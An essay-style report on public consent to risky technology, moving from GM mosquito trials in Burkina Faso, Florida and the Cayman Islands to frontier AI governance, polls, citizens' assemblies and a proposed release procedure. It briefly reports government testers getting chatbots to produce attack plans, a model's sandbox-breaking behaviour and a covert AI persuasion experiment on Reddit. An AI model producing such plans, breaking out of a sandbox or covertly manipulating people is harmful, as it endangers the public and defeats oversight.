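Nakkazi (2025), in *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research*, reports that the halt also disrupted the plans of scientists in Uganda who were working on their own modified mosquitoes. Mali had already left Target Malaria by 2024, for reasons that Gen-ethisches Netzwerk calls unclear. Tanzanian researchers nevertheless endorsed gene drives as a promising tool at their conference in June 2026. In Djibouti, researchers plan to test modified mosquitoes of a different malaria-carrying species, and LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* says the findings will inform larger studies. In November, *Malaria control* (2026) still treated who controls the risks and rules as an open question.

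Meanwhile, reported malaria cases in Burkina Faso fell by 32% between 2024 and 2025, to about 7.3 million, according to figures from the charity Malaria Consortium in allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). Reported deaths fell by 44%, from around 3,500 to just under 2,000. The charity says that deaths among children under five fell by almost 60%, but its own figures show a fall from over 2,200 to around 1,300, or about 41%.

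Critics of gene drives can cite this fall as evidence that existing methods work. It does not show that the government was right to stop the research, because releasing 16,000 male mosquitoes in one village could not have affected national figures. Many malaria deaths also go unreported. The World Health Organization estimated more than 16,000 malaria deaths in the country in 2023, so the case for finding better tools is still strong.

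### Two votes in the Florida Keys

The dispute in Florida was between neighbours. In 2010 the local mosquito control agency began planning a trial with Oxitec, a British company that makes genetically modified mosquitoes. The male mosquitoes carried a gene that killed their offspring before adulthood, which was meant to reduce the population of a species that spreads dengue and Zika. The agency's director told a public meeting in 2012 that people with the scientific background to evaluate risk should make the decision. When a resident asked where Oxitec had held the information events it described, an agency employee mentioned newspaper articles, weekly radio and talks to local commissions.

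Most of the people who spoke up were doubtful or opposed. Of the 45 residents who commented at town halls in 2012 and 2014, only one, a scientist, clearly supported the trial. The FDA, which then regulated the mosquitoes, received 2,641 online comments, most of them against it. Yet about 58% of the county's voters were in favour in the advisory vote of November 2016, so an agency that had relied on meetings and comments would have misjudged the county.

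In Key Haven, the suburb chosen for the trial, 65% voted against it. The votes were not binding, but the agency gave up the site and looked for others, so the county majority did not force the mosquitoes on the neighbourhood that had refused them.

The later decision is harder to defend. Oxitec withdrew the mosquito that people had voted on and replaced it with a new one, whose gene kills only the females. The surviving males can pass the gene on for several generations, until it dies out. The Environmental Protection Agency, which had taken over from the FDA, granted a permit in 2020, and Florida's state government also approved the trial. That August the mosquito agency's elected board voted 4–1 to go ahead. Releases began in spring 2021 on Cudjoe Key, Ramrod Key and Vaca Key. According to T-Invariant, several million mosquitoes were released in the Keys.

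Residents of those islands had taken part in the 2016 county vote but, unlike Key Haven residents, did not get a separate vote. The agency respected Key Haven's refusal by moving the trial, but it did not establish that the new host communities agreed. Supporters could point out that an elected board made the decision and that voters could replace its members. Under a nested rule, however, the new host communities should also have had a chance to refuse, and everyone should have known which mosquito they were deciding on.

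### An announcement after the release in the Cayman Islands

Oxitec had already run a trial with much less public debate. In 2010, it and the Cayman Islands' mosquito control unit released about three million modified male mosquitoes on Grand Cayman. The Cayman government had approved the trial, and Oxitec said residents had received information through local media and leaflets. Most people abroad, including many scientists working on similar mosquitoes, learned of the trial only that November, when the company announced that the releases had reduced the local mosquito population by about 80%.

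Critics complained that nobody had properly consulted residents about the risks, and that the publicity called the mosquitoes sterile without making clear that they were genetically modified. Residents who read only that the mosquitoes were sterile might have assumed they had been sterilised with radiation, like the insects countries had released for decades. Oxitec could fairly reply that it had followed the local rules. But by the time the wider public could examine the trial, it was too late to change its design or prevent it.

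Late disclosure also made the results less useful as evidence for the next community. At the 2012 meeting in Florida, a resident said there was too little independent research to support Oxitec's claims of success abroad. According to Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a Cayman minister said in 2018 that the company's trials there had failed. That judgement came after later releases and does not refute the 2010 result, but it shows why residents elsewhere would want someone other than the developer to measure success.

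### Which level should be able to refuse an AI model

A right to refuse an AI model does little for a body that controls nothing the model depends on. Key Haven could keep the modified mosquitoes out because their species seldom flies more than a few hundred metres. A town that voted against an AI model could stop its own offices from using it, but criminals elsewhere could still use it to attack the town's hospital.

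| Who refuses | What the refusal can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital or town | Tests and use on its own systems | Attacks by outside users |
| A country where the company sells access | Legal sale and use there | Harm caused by users abroad |
| The developer's home country | Training and release by that company | Release by a foreign rival |
| A group of countries | Release by companies in any member country | Release from a country outside the group |

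Each level should be able to refuse what it would host. If a hospital refuses tests on its own computers, its refusal should be final, even if the government supports the tests. A national or international public authority should decide on a general release, because no smaller body can protect the people exposed.

The authority should also be able to stop a model after approving it, since new evidence may appear. But it should have to say what has changed, and a court or other independent body should be able to review the decision. In Burkina Faso, a ministry overruled its own agency without a clear explanation, so neither the project nor its critics learned what would have made the release acceptable. A model that could do severe harm should stay switched off during the review. A mistaken pause can cause problems for people who depend on the model, so the review needs a deadline.

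Developers would also need a rule about new versions, because they update their models far more often than Oxitec changed its mosquito. A public vote on every update would be impractical, and people would soon stop paying attention. Approval could instead cover a stated set of abilities and safeguards. If a new version gained the ability to break into computers without supervision, the developer would have to seek approval again.

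### When one country agrees and its neighbours do not

Target Malaria has also worked in Ghana, directly south of Burkina Faso. If Ghana one day approved a gene drive, the mosquitoes could spread into Burkina Faso, which had expelled the project. The Cartagena Protocol, an international agreement on modified organisms, requires governments to notify neighbours about some releases that may accidentally cross borders, but it gives those neighbours no general veto. A veto would have a drawback too, because Burkina Faso could then stop Ghana from using a gene drive to protect its children from malaria.

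If people can use an AI model only through the company's own computers, the company can block customers in a country that refuses it. That country's hospitals would still be exposed to attacks made with the model from abroad, so its government should receive the safety results before release and have a quick way to report harm. The country that approved the model should have to investigate those reports and make the company compensate foreign victims on the same terms as domestic ones.

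A model that anyone can download is more like a gene drive, since one country's permission in effect decides for all the others. This makes mistakes likely even if most governments are careful. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each of 20 governments independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If any one of them can permit the release, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Unanimity has the opposite problem, since a single refusal blocks everything.

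Requiring 14 of the 20 to agree would make a mistaken release extremely unlikely in this example, but it would also block some good models. If a model were safe and useful, and each government had a 70% chance of recognising this, 14 or more would approve it only about 61% of the time. Real governments influence one another and share advisers, so they would make the same mistakes more often than in this example. A high threshold is still reasonable for a downloadable model that could help people kill on a large scale, because nobody can recall it. For a less dangerous model, notice and compensation may be enough.

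No international body can currently impose such a rule on every country. Some governments would also abuse it. One might refuse a model because it helps citizens get around censorship. A government that refuses a model should therefore have to identify a risk to people within its borders, and the body's other members should be able to disregard a refusal that doesn't identify one. Until such a body exists, a developer considering a downloadable release should treat a well-founded objection from a foreign government as a reason to keep the model on its own computers, even if its home government would allow the release.

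## How the public takes part in frontier AI decisions today

The United States has no general approval requirement for frontier models. People there can learn about a model, give an opinion on it, or try to block it through their elected officials. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes "Democracy Levels" for judging how democratic an organisation's decisions about AI are. A simpler way to sort current practices is by who chose the question put to the public and whether anyone had to follow the answer.

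| Practice | The public's part | Who chooses the question | Does the answer bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | Consulted | The pollster or its client | No |
| Public input into a model's rules | Consulted | The developer | No |
| Published risk report | Informed | The developer | No |
| Outside assessors inside a company | Informed, if the assessors publish | The developer and the assessors | No |
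| Election | Can replace officials | Parties and candidates | Yes, on who governs, but seldom on AI itself |
| Legislation | Can block, through representatives | Legislators | Yes, within one country |

### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans polled want AI development to slow down or follow stricter rules, but pollsters have asked them quite different questions. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports answers to a question about a pause. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a Change Research survey in which respondents weighed regulation against America's lead. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters had to choose between policies.

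| Poll | Sample and dates | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,509 US adults, 30 July to 4 August 2025 | Support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% in favour, 16% opposed, 17% unsure |
| Change Research | 2,702 registered voters, 3–7 April 2026 | Stricter regulation, even if the US might lose its lead to China | A majority preferred stricter regulation |
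| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Mandatory safety and security standards, or another policy | Mandatory standards beat every alternative |

People who favour a pause may have different policies in mind. Verasight asked about a pause that would end when stronger regulations were in place. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven. Congress could end the first pause by passing a law, while the second might never end. Support for the two was nearly the same, so many respondents were probably endorsing caution in general rather than a particular plan.

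*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% favoured pausing both AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. If pollsters asked about both in one question, as this description suggests, some people may have said yes because they did not want a data centre nearby.

People can support a pause and still want AI. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits. About 36% agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create it.

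As with surveys for emergency trials, poll results depend on how pollsters count the answers. Verasight reported 67% support for a pause, but it could have reported 80% if it had left out people who were unsure. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for AI safety rules, and it chose the alternatives that respondents compared with mandatory standards. It also recruited its sample from web panels, according to its *AI Toplines* (2026), so respondents had already signed up to take surveys.

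Polls provide less information about who the public thinks should decide. A Fox News poll in late 2025 found that voters wanted AI development to go slowly but did not know who should direct it. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, writes that polls indicate only broadly how people might judge different proposals. None of these polls asked respondents about a particular model after showing them its test results, and none surveyed people in other countries whom an American model could harm.

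Opinions could also change as people use AI more. Gallup found that 56% of those who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible trusted it at least somewhat to make fair decisions, compared with 30% of those who preferred to keep safety rules. Trust may make people favour speed, or using AI may lead to both. Either way, a 2025 poll is weak evidence of what the public would accept in 2027.

### Public input into the rules for models

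AI companies have sometimes asked the public more detailed questions. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by Hélène Landemore, reports that this model gave less biased answers than the standard one in some areas. Landemore is a political theorist at Yale who helps design citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot deliberate and make recommendations.

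The exercise did not become Anthropic's normal way of writing rules. A small internal team wrote the new constitution that the company published for its Claude models in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts. Anthropic had asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. But the survey left out non-users, and users who said what they hoped to do with AI were not giving the company permission to release a product.

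OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also in 2023, chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to test ways of consulting the public. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), one team's report, discussed who should make decisions about frontier AI and under what oversight. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it never led to anything close to what a company of OpenAI's reach could support. OpenAI later surveyed about 1,000 people on how its models should behave and changed some of its rules in response, according to its *Collective alignment* (2025).

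Meta has held larger discussions. In 2022 it brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. It then held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people, to discuss questions such as what chatbots should tell users and how long companies should keep data. These forums show that companies can organise deliberation across borders. But Meta chose the subjects and decided what to do with the answers.

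Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, calls such exercises little more than "market research" because companies ask people how they would adjust AI but never whether anyone should build it. This is partly unfair to Collective Constitutional AI, because the public's answers changed a real model. But the contrast with Nantucket supports Lovely's main point. Islanders there could choose between designs for the mice, and were also promised that the project would end if they rejected it.

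Public authorities have begun to run their own consultations on AI. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI and Engaged California. These efforts aim to inform policy with public opinion, so the answers go to officials who could make them law, as well as to companies that could use them in products.

### Risk reports and outside assessors

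Developers also publish reports on the dangers of their models. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Such a report helps outsiders argue with the company, but they have no formal way to reject its rating.

Even an alarming disclosure may change little. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that investors still valued the company at $1.5 trillion. People who disliked the risk could decline to buy the shares, but that did not reduce their exposure to the models.

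The public can sometimes learn about risks from someone other than the developer. Kornbluh reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, posed as attackers and got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid. Each took less than 12 hours.

Outside assessors now work inside some companies too. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each assessor publishes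 independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

This is a clear improvement on reports written only by the developer. Like a data monitoring committee, though, the assessors have privileged access but no power to stop anything. If an assessor thinks a model is too dangerous, they can publish that opinion, perhaps after a delay, but the company can still release the model. How much the public learns also depends on what the company redacts, and readers cannot check the redactions.

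### Elections, the White House and Amodei's plan

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 after a campaign in which AI was newly prominent. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) argued that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It still argued that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. Elections give people real power over a government, but a voter who cares about AI, taxes and abortion has to express all three opinions with one vote.

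Important decisions can also bypass the legislature. According to Austin, Trump first threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. In late September, company leaders signed a voluntary White House accord that allowed them to meet regularly and set safety standards. The next morning, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who had attended the signing, revealed that his agency was investigating several of the companies. Austin objects that neither Congress nor the public voted on any of this, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation. Trump's supporters could answer that the public had elected him.

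OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also creating a body to coordinate safety tests and incident reports. The companies compare it to FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin replies that FINRA works because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the new AI body has no such overseer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stronger role for the government. Under his plan, frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training. A developer with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

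Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. The criticism has some merit, because large companies can afford tests and legal reviews that might keep a smaller rival from catching up. But the waiting period would burden the leading company most, and that might well be Anthropic. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by having officials with no ties to the companies write the tests.

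The plan would give an outside body the power to stop a model before the developer uses it internally, a power that neither public input exercises nor assessors have. The public would still have only an indirect say. The plan also goes less far than the temporary pause that two-thirds of Verasight's respondents favoured.

### Whether companies need consent to impose AI risk

Torres (2026, *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. Lovely makes a similar charge against Amodei, who chose to develop AI while believing that it threatened human extinction. Lovely argues that if an entrepreneur had built the first nuclear weapons, nobody would have found it enough for that person to be open to governments having a say in their use. A democratic process would start with whether to build the technology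 at all.

Amodei says that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. Lovely quotes him as saying that representative governments might contribute to Claude's constitution, but not today, because legislatures are slow. Amodei has also suggested joint oversight by several democracies, which would be "the work of years". Yet he has written that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses could arrive as soon as 2027. If both forecasts are right, the oversight would come too late. His November plan partly addresses this, since Congress could give regulators the power to block training much sooner, but it does not include asking the public whether companies should build such AI.

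The polls do not settle whether the public would refuse, though Lovely is confident that it would. Nearly half of Americans reject the idea that creating AI is wrong in itself, but the Wisconsin question did not mention replacing human labour or a risk of extinction. Someone could support AI that finds new drugs but vote against AI that makes every worker unnecessary.

Others think existing institutions already provide enough legitimacy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and for people having agency. According to Democracy Without Borders, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has said he would prefer that the current companies set reasonable boundaries. One argument for this view relies on customers. More than a billion people choose to use AI, which is good evidence that they find it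 useful, but customers can accept a risk only on their own behalf.

The argument from elected government is stronger because governments can act for people who do not use AI. Steel argues that lawful medical research in a democracy already has the community's permission, and the same reasoning applies to AI. Officials also have to consider dangers that a single public meeting might miss. Swartz names Trump, Sacks and Senator Ted Cruz among those who say strict rules could cause America to lose its lead over China. Kornbluh accepts that democratic governments should control AI but argues that they need a much faster way to do it. Landemore (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, goes further and says that elected officials, experts and companies should not be the only ones to decide what AI is for.

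People who favour expert regulators can point to medicine, where few patients could judge a trial's design. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey found some support for relying on expertise, with respondents wanting 57% of the focus in policy debates to be on science and 42% on the public's values. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help criminals attack hospitals, but they have no special authority to decide how many such attacks to accept in exchange for a faster cure for cancer.

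An elected government therefore has the best claim to approve AI risks for its own citizens, provided it considers those risks and can reject them. If it has neither approved nor rejected a model, the developer has much weaker permission, because the lack of a decision may only mean that Congress could not agree on a bill.

### The Reddit experiment

AI companies can argue, with some reason, that nobody can consent on behalf of everyone. Researchers at the University of Zurich could not say the same of r/changemyview, the Reddit forum they studied, where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. The forum had about 3.8 million members, published rules and volunteer moderators whom the researchers could have contacted.

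In April 2025, the moderators of an online forum announced that researchers had experimented on its users without permission. Over several months, the researchers had posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments to test how persuasive AI could be. They posted some under invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, they used AI to guess the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the person they were replying to from that person's earlier posts. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told the moderators about the experiment only afterwards.

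The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the study. They said that telling users about the AI would have made the experiment impossible, that they had checked each comment for harm, and that the subject's importance justified breaking the rules. People do need to know how well AI can manipulate them, and users may react differently to comments they know come from AI.

But impracticability is only one of the EFIC rule's many conditions. No forum user faced an emergency, and the study offered users no direct benefit. The researchers could have asked the moderators to recruit volunteers who knew that some comments might come from AI, but not which ones. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on the forum's users.

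A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said it would review such studies more strictly. The team decided not to publish. The moderators could not have given individual consent for 3.8 million people, but the researchers should at least have respected the refusal already stated in the rules.

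### A citizens' assembly to set the pace

For frontier AI, someone would have to create a group like the moderators, with a better claim to represent the people affected. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital affairs minister. An earlier article, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023), argued for choosing citizens by lot to help govern AI.

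The proposal starts from the difficulty of slowing down alone. In the 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies say that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Landemore and Tang see two linked races, one between companies and one between Washington and Beijing. American companies and officials use the race with Beijing to excuse the race between companies.

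Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag, but will settle for a hare if the others seem likely to leave.

Suppose a company gains 10 points if every company slows down, 6 if it races, and nothing if it slows down while a rival races. It should slow down if it is more than 60% sure that all its rivals will. If it has four rivals who decide independently and are equally likely to slow down, each would have to be more than about 88% likely to do so. A company can therefore race even though it would prefer a shared slowdown and thinks each rival will probably slow down.

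Assurance can solve this problem without a world government that forces everyone to slow down. Landemore and Tang say it requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Assessors inside companies could supply some of the verification, but the companies engage them and they judge models against the companies' own risk thresholds, so they cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An assembly that belonged to neither side might be more believable.

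Landemore and Tang want the assembly to represent humanity's diversity. If 1,000 members were drawn by lottery from the world's population, roughly 170 would come from China and about 40 from the United States. That would match where people live, but American politicians might not accept the assembly's advice. Members from authoritarian countries might also fear punishment for disagreeing with their governments, so the organisers would have to protect their identities or let them vote in secret.

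The assembly's power would come from trust and assurance instead of coercion. In August, Landemore proposed a broader global consultation that would end in a similar assembly. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or computer chips. She compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite although no court can enforce it. She admits that many governments violate the declaration daily.

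This would be a weak protection against a company that expected to win the race. In the example above, suppose that racing while everyone else slowed down were worth 12 points instead of 6. Racing would then score higher whatever the others did, and trust alone could not stop a company from racing. Landemore and Tang reply, in effect, that a lead is not worth that much if the race might ruin everyone. Some officials evidently disagree, including one at the Federal Trade Commission whom Austin quotes as saying, "We need to win this SI race absolutely", where SI stands for superintelligence. The proposal's success depends heavily on whether the American and Chinese governments come to fear the race more than they fear losing it.

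An assembly also needs the right tasks. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical accident, which takes speed, expertise and sometimes secret information. In an emergency, officials would act within limits an assembly had set in advance. On this view, citizens could decide what evidence would justify a slowdown, while inspectors determined whether a company had complied.

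Time is another difficulty. Landemore suggests starting with a chatbot consultation, which could produce a first draft within months. Online deliberation between people would follow, and then national assemblies, referendums and a global assembly. The first step would give a large role to the companies whose conduct is in question. Landemore also cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that the answers of 25 leading models often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared. Outsiders would therefore need to check the models' summaries.

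A smaller design avoids some of these problems by giving people time to learn and a definite decision to make. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a national council of 100 representative people who would train for three months, then serve for two years and select three constitutions for AI models. But experts from government and industry would compile the training material, and AI companies would supply some of the constitutions, so the council could still be choosing between options that insiders prefer.

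The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects that researchers pay too much attention to lotteries and deliberation and too little to the lasting publics through which people act together. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, by one of the same writers, accepts that many supporters of assemblies are sincere. The objection matters most after an assembly has reported, because its members go home while a company that dislikes the recommendations can keep lobbying for years. Trade unions, patients' groups and political parties can keep pressing for those recommendations and can threaten officials with defeat at the next election.

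## A consent procedure for one frontier model release

Suppose a company in a country of 50 million people wants to sell access to an AI model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Hospitals and water companies could use it to repair their systems, and criminals could use it to break into them. The company's tests suggest a small chance that the release will lead to an attack that kills about 1,000 people, most of whom have never used the model. The company, the country and the risk figures are invented, and nobody has tried the whole procedure described here.

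The example assumes that a public authority can block the release. No US agency has that general power, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would create it. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the power would cover releases as well as internal training. The example also assumes that the company agreed on containment rules with outsiders before its own staff used the model, so only the decision on release remains.

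| Step | Weeks | Practice it borrows | Sign that it has become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published justification | 1–2 | Written findings in emergency trials | The same text would fit any model the company makes |
| Map of those exposed | 1–4 | The two communities that emergency researchers consult | The final list is the company's first draft |
| Independent information | 3–7 | The information sheet and glossary in Bana | The company could use the text as advertising |
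| Test of understanding | 8–11 | The audit in Bana | A poor result does not delay the vote |
| Deliberating panel | 12–13 | Community agreement and citizens' assemblies | Members can set conditions but cannot refuse |
| Decision by the authority | 14–16 | Review by an IRB and a regulator | The reply to the panel ignores its reasons |
| Staged release | 17–28 | Small mosquito trials before larger ones | Each stage opens on its planned date whatever happened in the last |
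| Monitoring | From 17 | Data monitoring committees | The monitors learn of accidents from the news |
| Conditions for stopping | Set by 13, in force from 17 | Stopping rules in trials | The company renegotiates a limit after crossing it |

### Stating the risk and finding who bears it

The company begins by publishing its reasons for the release and its estimate of the risk. Someone also has to define how much risk is too much, which AI companies have done poorly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and no company reached 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a way to measure them.

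The public authority should therefore set the limit, and do so before it sees the company's estimate. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set such limits. They also warn that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy they discuss is having different assessors estimate different parts of the risk.

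In this case, one team estimates a 10% to 50% chance that criminals get round the model's safeguards within a year. Another estimates a 1% to 4% chance that those criminals then disable many hospitals at once. A third estimates a 10% chance that such an attack kills about 1,000 people. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500. No team knows the others' figures, so none can adjust its own to bring the total under the limit.

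Whether that risk is large depends on who bears it. At 1 in 500, the expected number of deaths is two a year, or one for every 25 million residents. Koessler and colleagues cite British nuclear regulation, which treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million and unacceptable above 1 in 10,000. The average resident's risk is far below the broadly acceptable limit. But if all the deaths would occur among 200,000 people who depend on urgent hospital care, each of them would face a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times that limit.

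An average also doesn't distinguish two deaths every year from 1,000 deaths in one year out of 500. Many regulators set a separate limit for accidents that kill several people at once, and the authority should do the same. These estimates are too uncertain to settle the decision by themselves. Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk limits inform decisions about AI but not determine them.

To draft the map of those exposed, the company traces how the model could cause harm. The authority publishes the draft, and any group then has two weeks to argue that it belongs on the map. An association of dialysis patients might point out that its members need both a working clinic and clean water, so an attack on either could kill them. The authority should ask such a group for a plausible route to harm rather than proof, because the company holds most of the evidence. In this example, the final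 map has five groups: urgent hospital patients, dialysis patients, hospital staff, water company staff and the people who maintain widely used software.

### Information that the company does not write

An independent body writes a short account of the model for the panel and the public. It has access to the company's test results and critics. The account must distinguish measured risks from guesses. The company has three days to point out factual errors, and the body publishes each correction the company requests.

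The body should write the facts itself and add two signed pages, one by the company and one by a critic. A single agreed text is easier to read, but it may hide a real disagreement in vague language. If each side wrote its own text instead, readers would have to work out which facts are in dispute.

It also runs a survey so the panel knows how common particular worries are. For a random sample, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where *n* is the number of people who answer and *p* is the share who give a particular answer. The margin is largest when *p* is one half.

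| People who answer | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 percentage points |
| 385 | 5 points |
| 97 | 10 points |
| 50 | 14 points |

If 5% of the country depends on urgent hospital care, a survey of 1,000 people will include only about 50 of them. If half of those 50 oppose the release, the true figure among all such patients could be anywhere from 36% to 64%. To reach 385 of them, enough for a margin of 5 points, the body would need to question 7,700 people in a general survey. Sampling each exposed group separately, through hospitals and associations, is much cheaper. With 385 people from each of the five groups and 1,000 from the general public, the survey needs 2,925 answers. Very small groups need fewer: if a country had only 600 software maintainers, 235 answers would give the same margin.

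These margins cover only sampling error, and the wording of a question can matter more. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The body should therefore give half of the respondents one wording and half another, and publish both results.

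### The panel and its pass mark

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies" for decisions about personal data, including its use to train AI models. People chosen by lot would hear from different sides, then decide on behalf of everyone affected whether to consent and on what conditions. The paper presents the assemblies as a design for the future and does not test them. The design suits a model release because members can refuse consent, which most public consultations do not allow.

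The panel has 100 paid members chosen by lot, 50 from the whole adult population and 10 from each of the five exposed groups. Approval requires 67 votes overall, including at least 26 of the 50 votes from the exposed groups, so people who face little danger cannot outvote those who face most of it.

The high threshold also guards against an unlucky draw. If the public were evenly split and all 100 panel members were chosen from it by lot, a panel that needed 51 votes would approve the release 46% of the time. One that needed 67 would approve it less than once in 1,000 draws. But the panel would also refuse some releases that most people would accept. If 60% of the public would approve after hearing the evidence, a panel drawn this way would reach 67 votes only about 9% of the time. That bias is reasonable when a mistake could kill 1,000 people, but not for a model that could do little harm.

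Before they vote, members explain five points in their own words: what the model can do, how it could hurt someone who never uses it, how uncertain the risk estimate is, what the company could undo after a release, and what the country loses if the model is not released. Their explanation of the uncertainty includes the fact that the company has not shown the model to be safe. Two examiners with no ties to the company mark the answers.

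At least 84 of the 100 members must explain all five points, a pass mark derived from the voting rule. Approval takes 67 votes, so even if the remaining members, at most 16, all vote in favour, at least 51 votes come from people who understood what they were approving. In Bana, only 60% of those asked could describe the release protocol. With 60 informed members, an approval could include as few as 27 informed votes.

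If fewer than 84 members pass, the independent body explains the difficult points again and members retake the test. Members who fail can still vote. If fewer than 84 pass the second time, the vote is delayed by two weeks, because the explanation is probably at fault.

Members can approve, refuse or approve with conditions. They might require the company to offer the model free to hospitals for the first six weeks, or to keep it from running attacks without a person's approval. The authority writes these conditions into the permit, so the company cannot drop them later.

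### The authority's answer

The authority has three weeks to decide. It can refuse a model that the panel approved, for instance if an intelligence agency knows of a threat that the panel was unaware of. It is harder to decide whether the authority can approve a model that the panel refused.

Making the panel's refusal binding would come closest to community agreement, but 34 people chosen by lot could then deny the whole country a useful technology. Unlike a government, they cannot be voted out. The authority should therefore be able to overrule the panel, but only after answering each of its reasons in writing and waiting 30 days so that opponents can go to court.

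Without a duty to answer the panel, the authority could thank it and carry on as planned. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of formal consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns. An outsider can check whether the same thing is happening here by comparing the authority's reply with the panel's reasons. The panel had no influence on the reply if it could have been written before the panel met.

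### Release, monitoring and stopping

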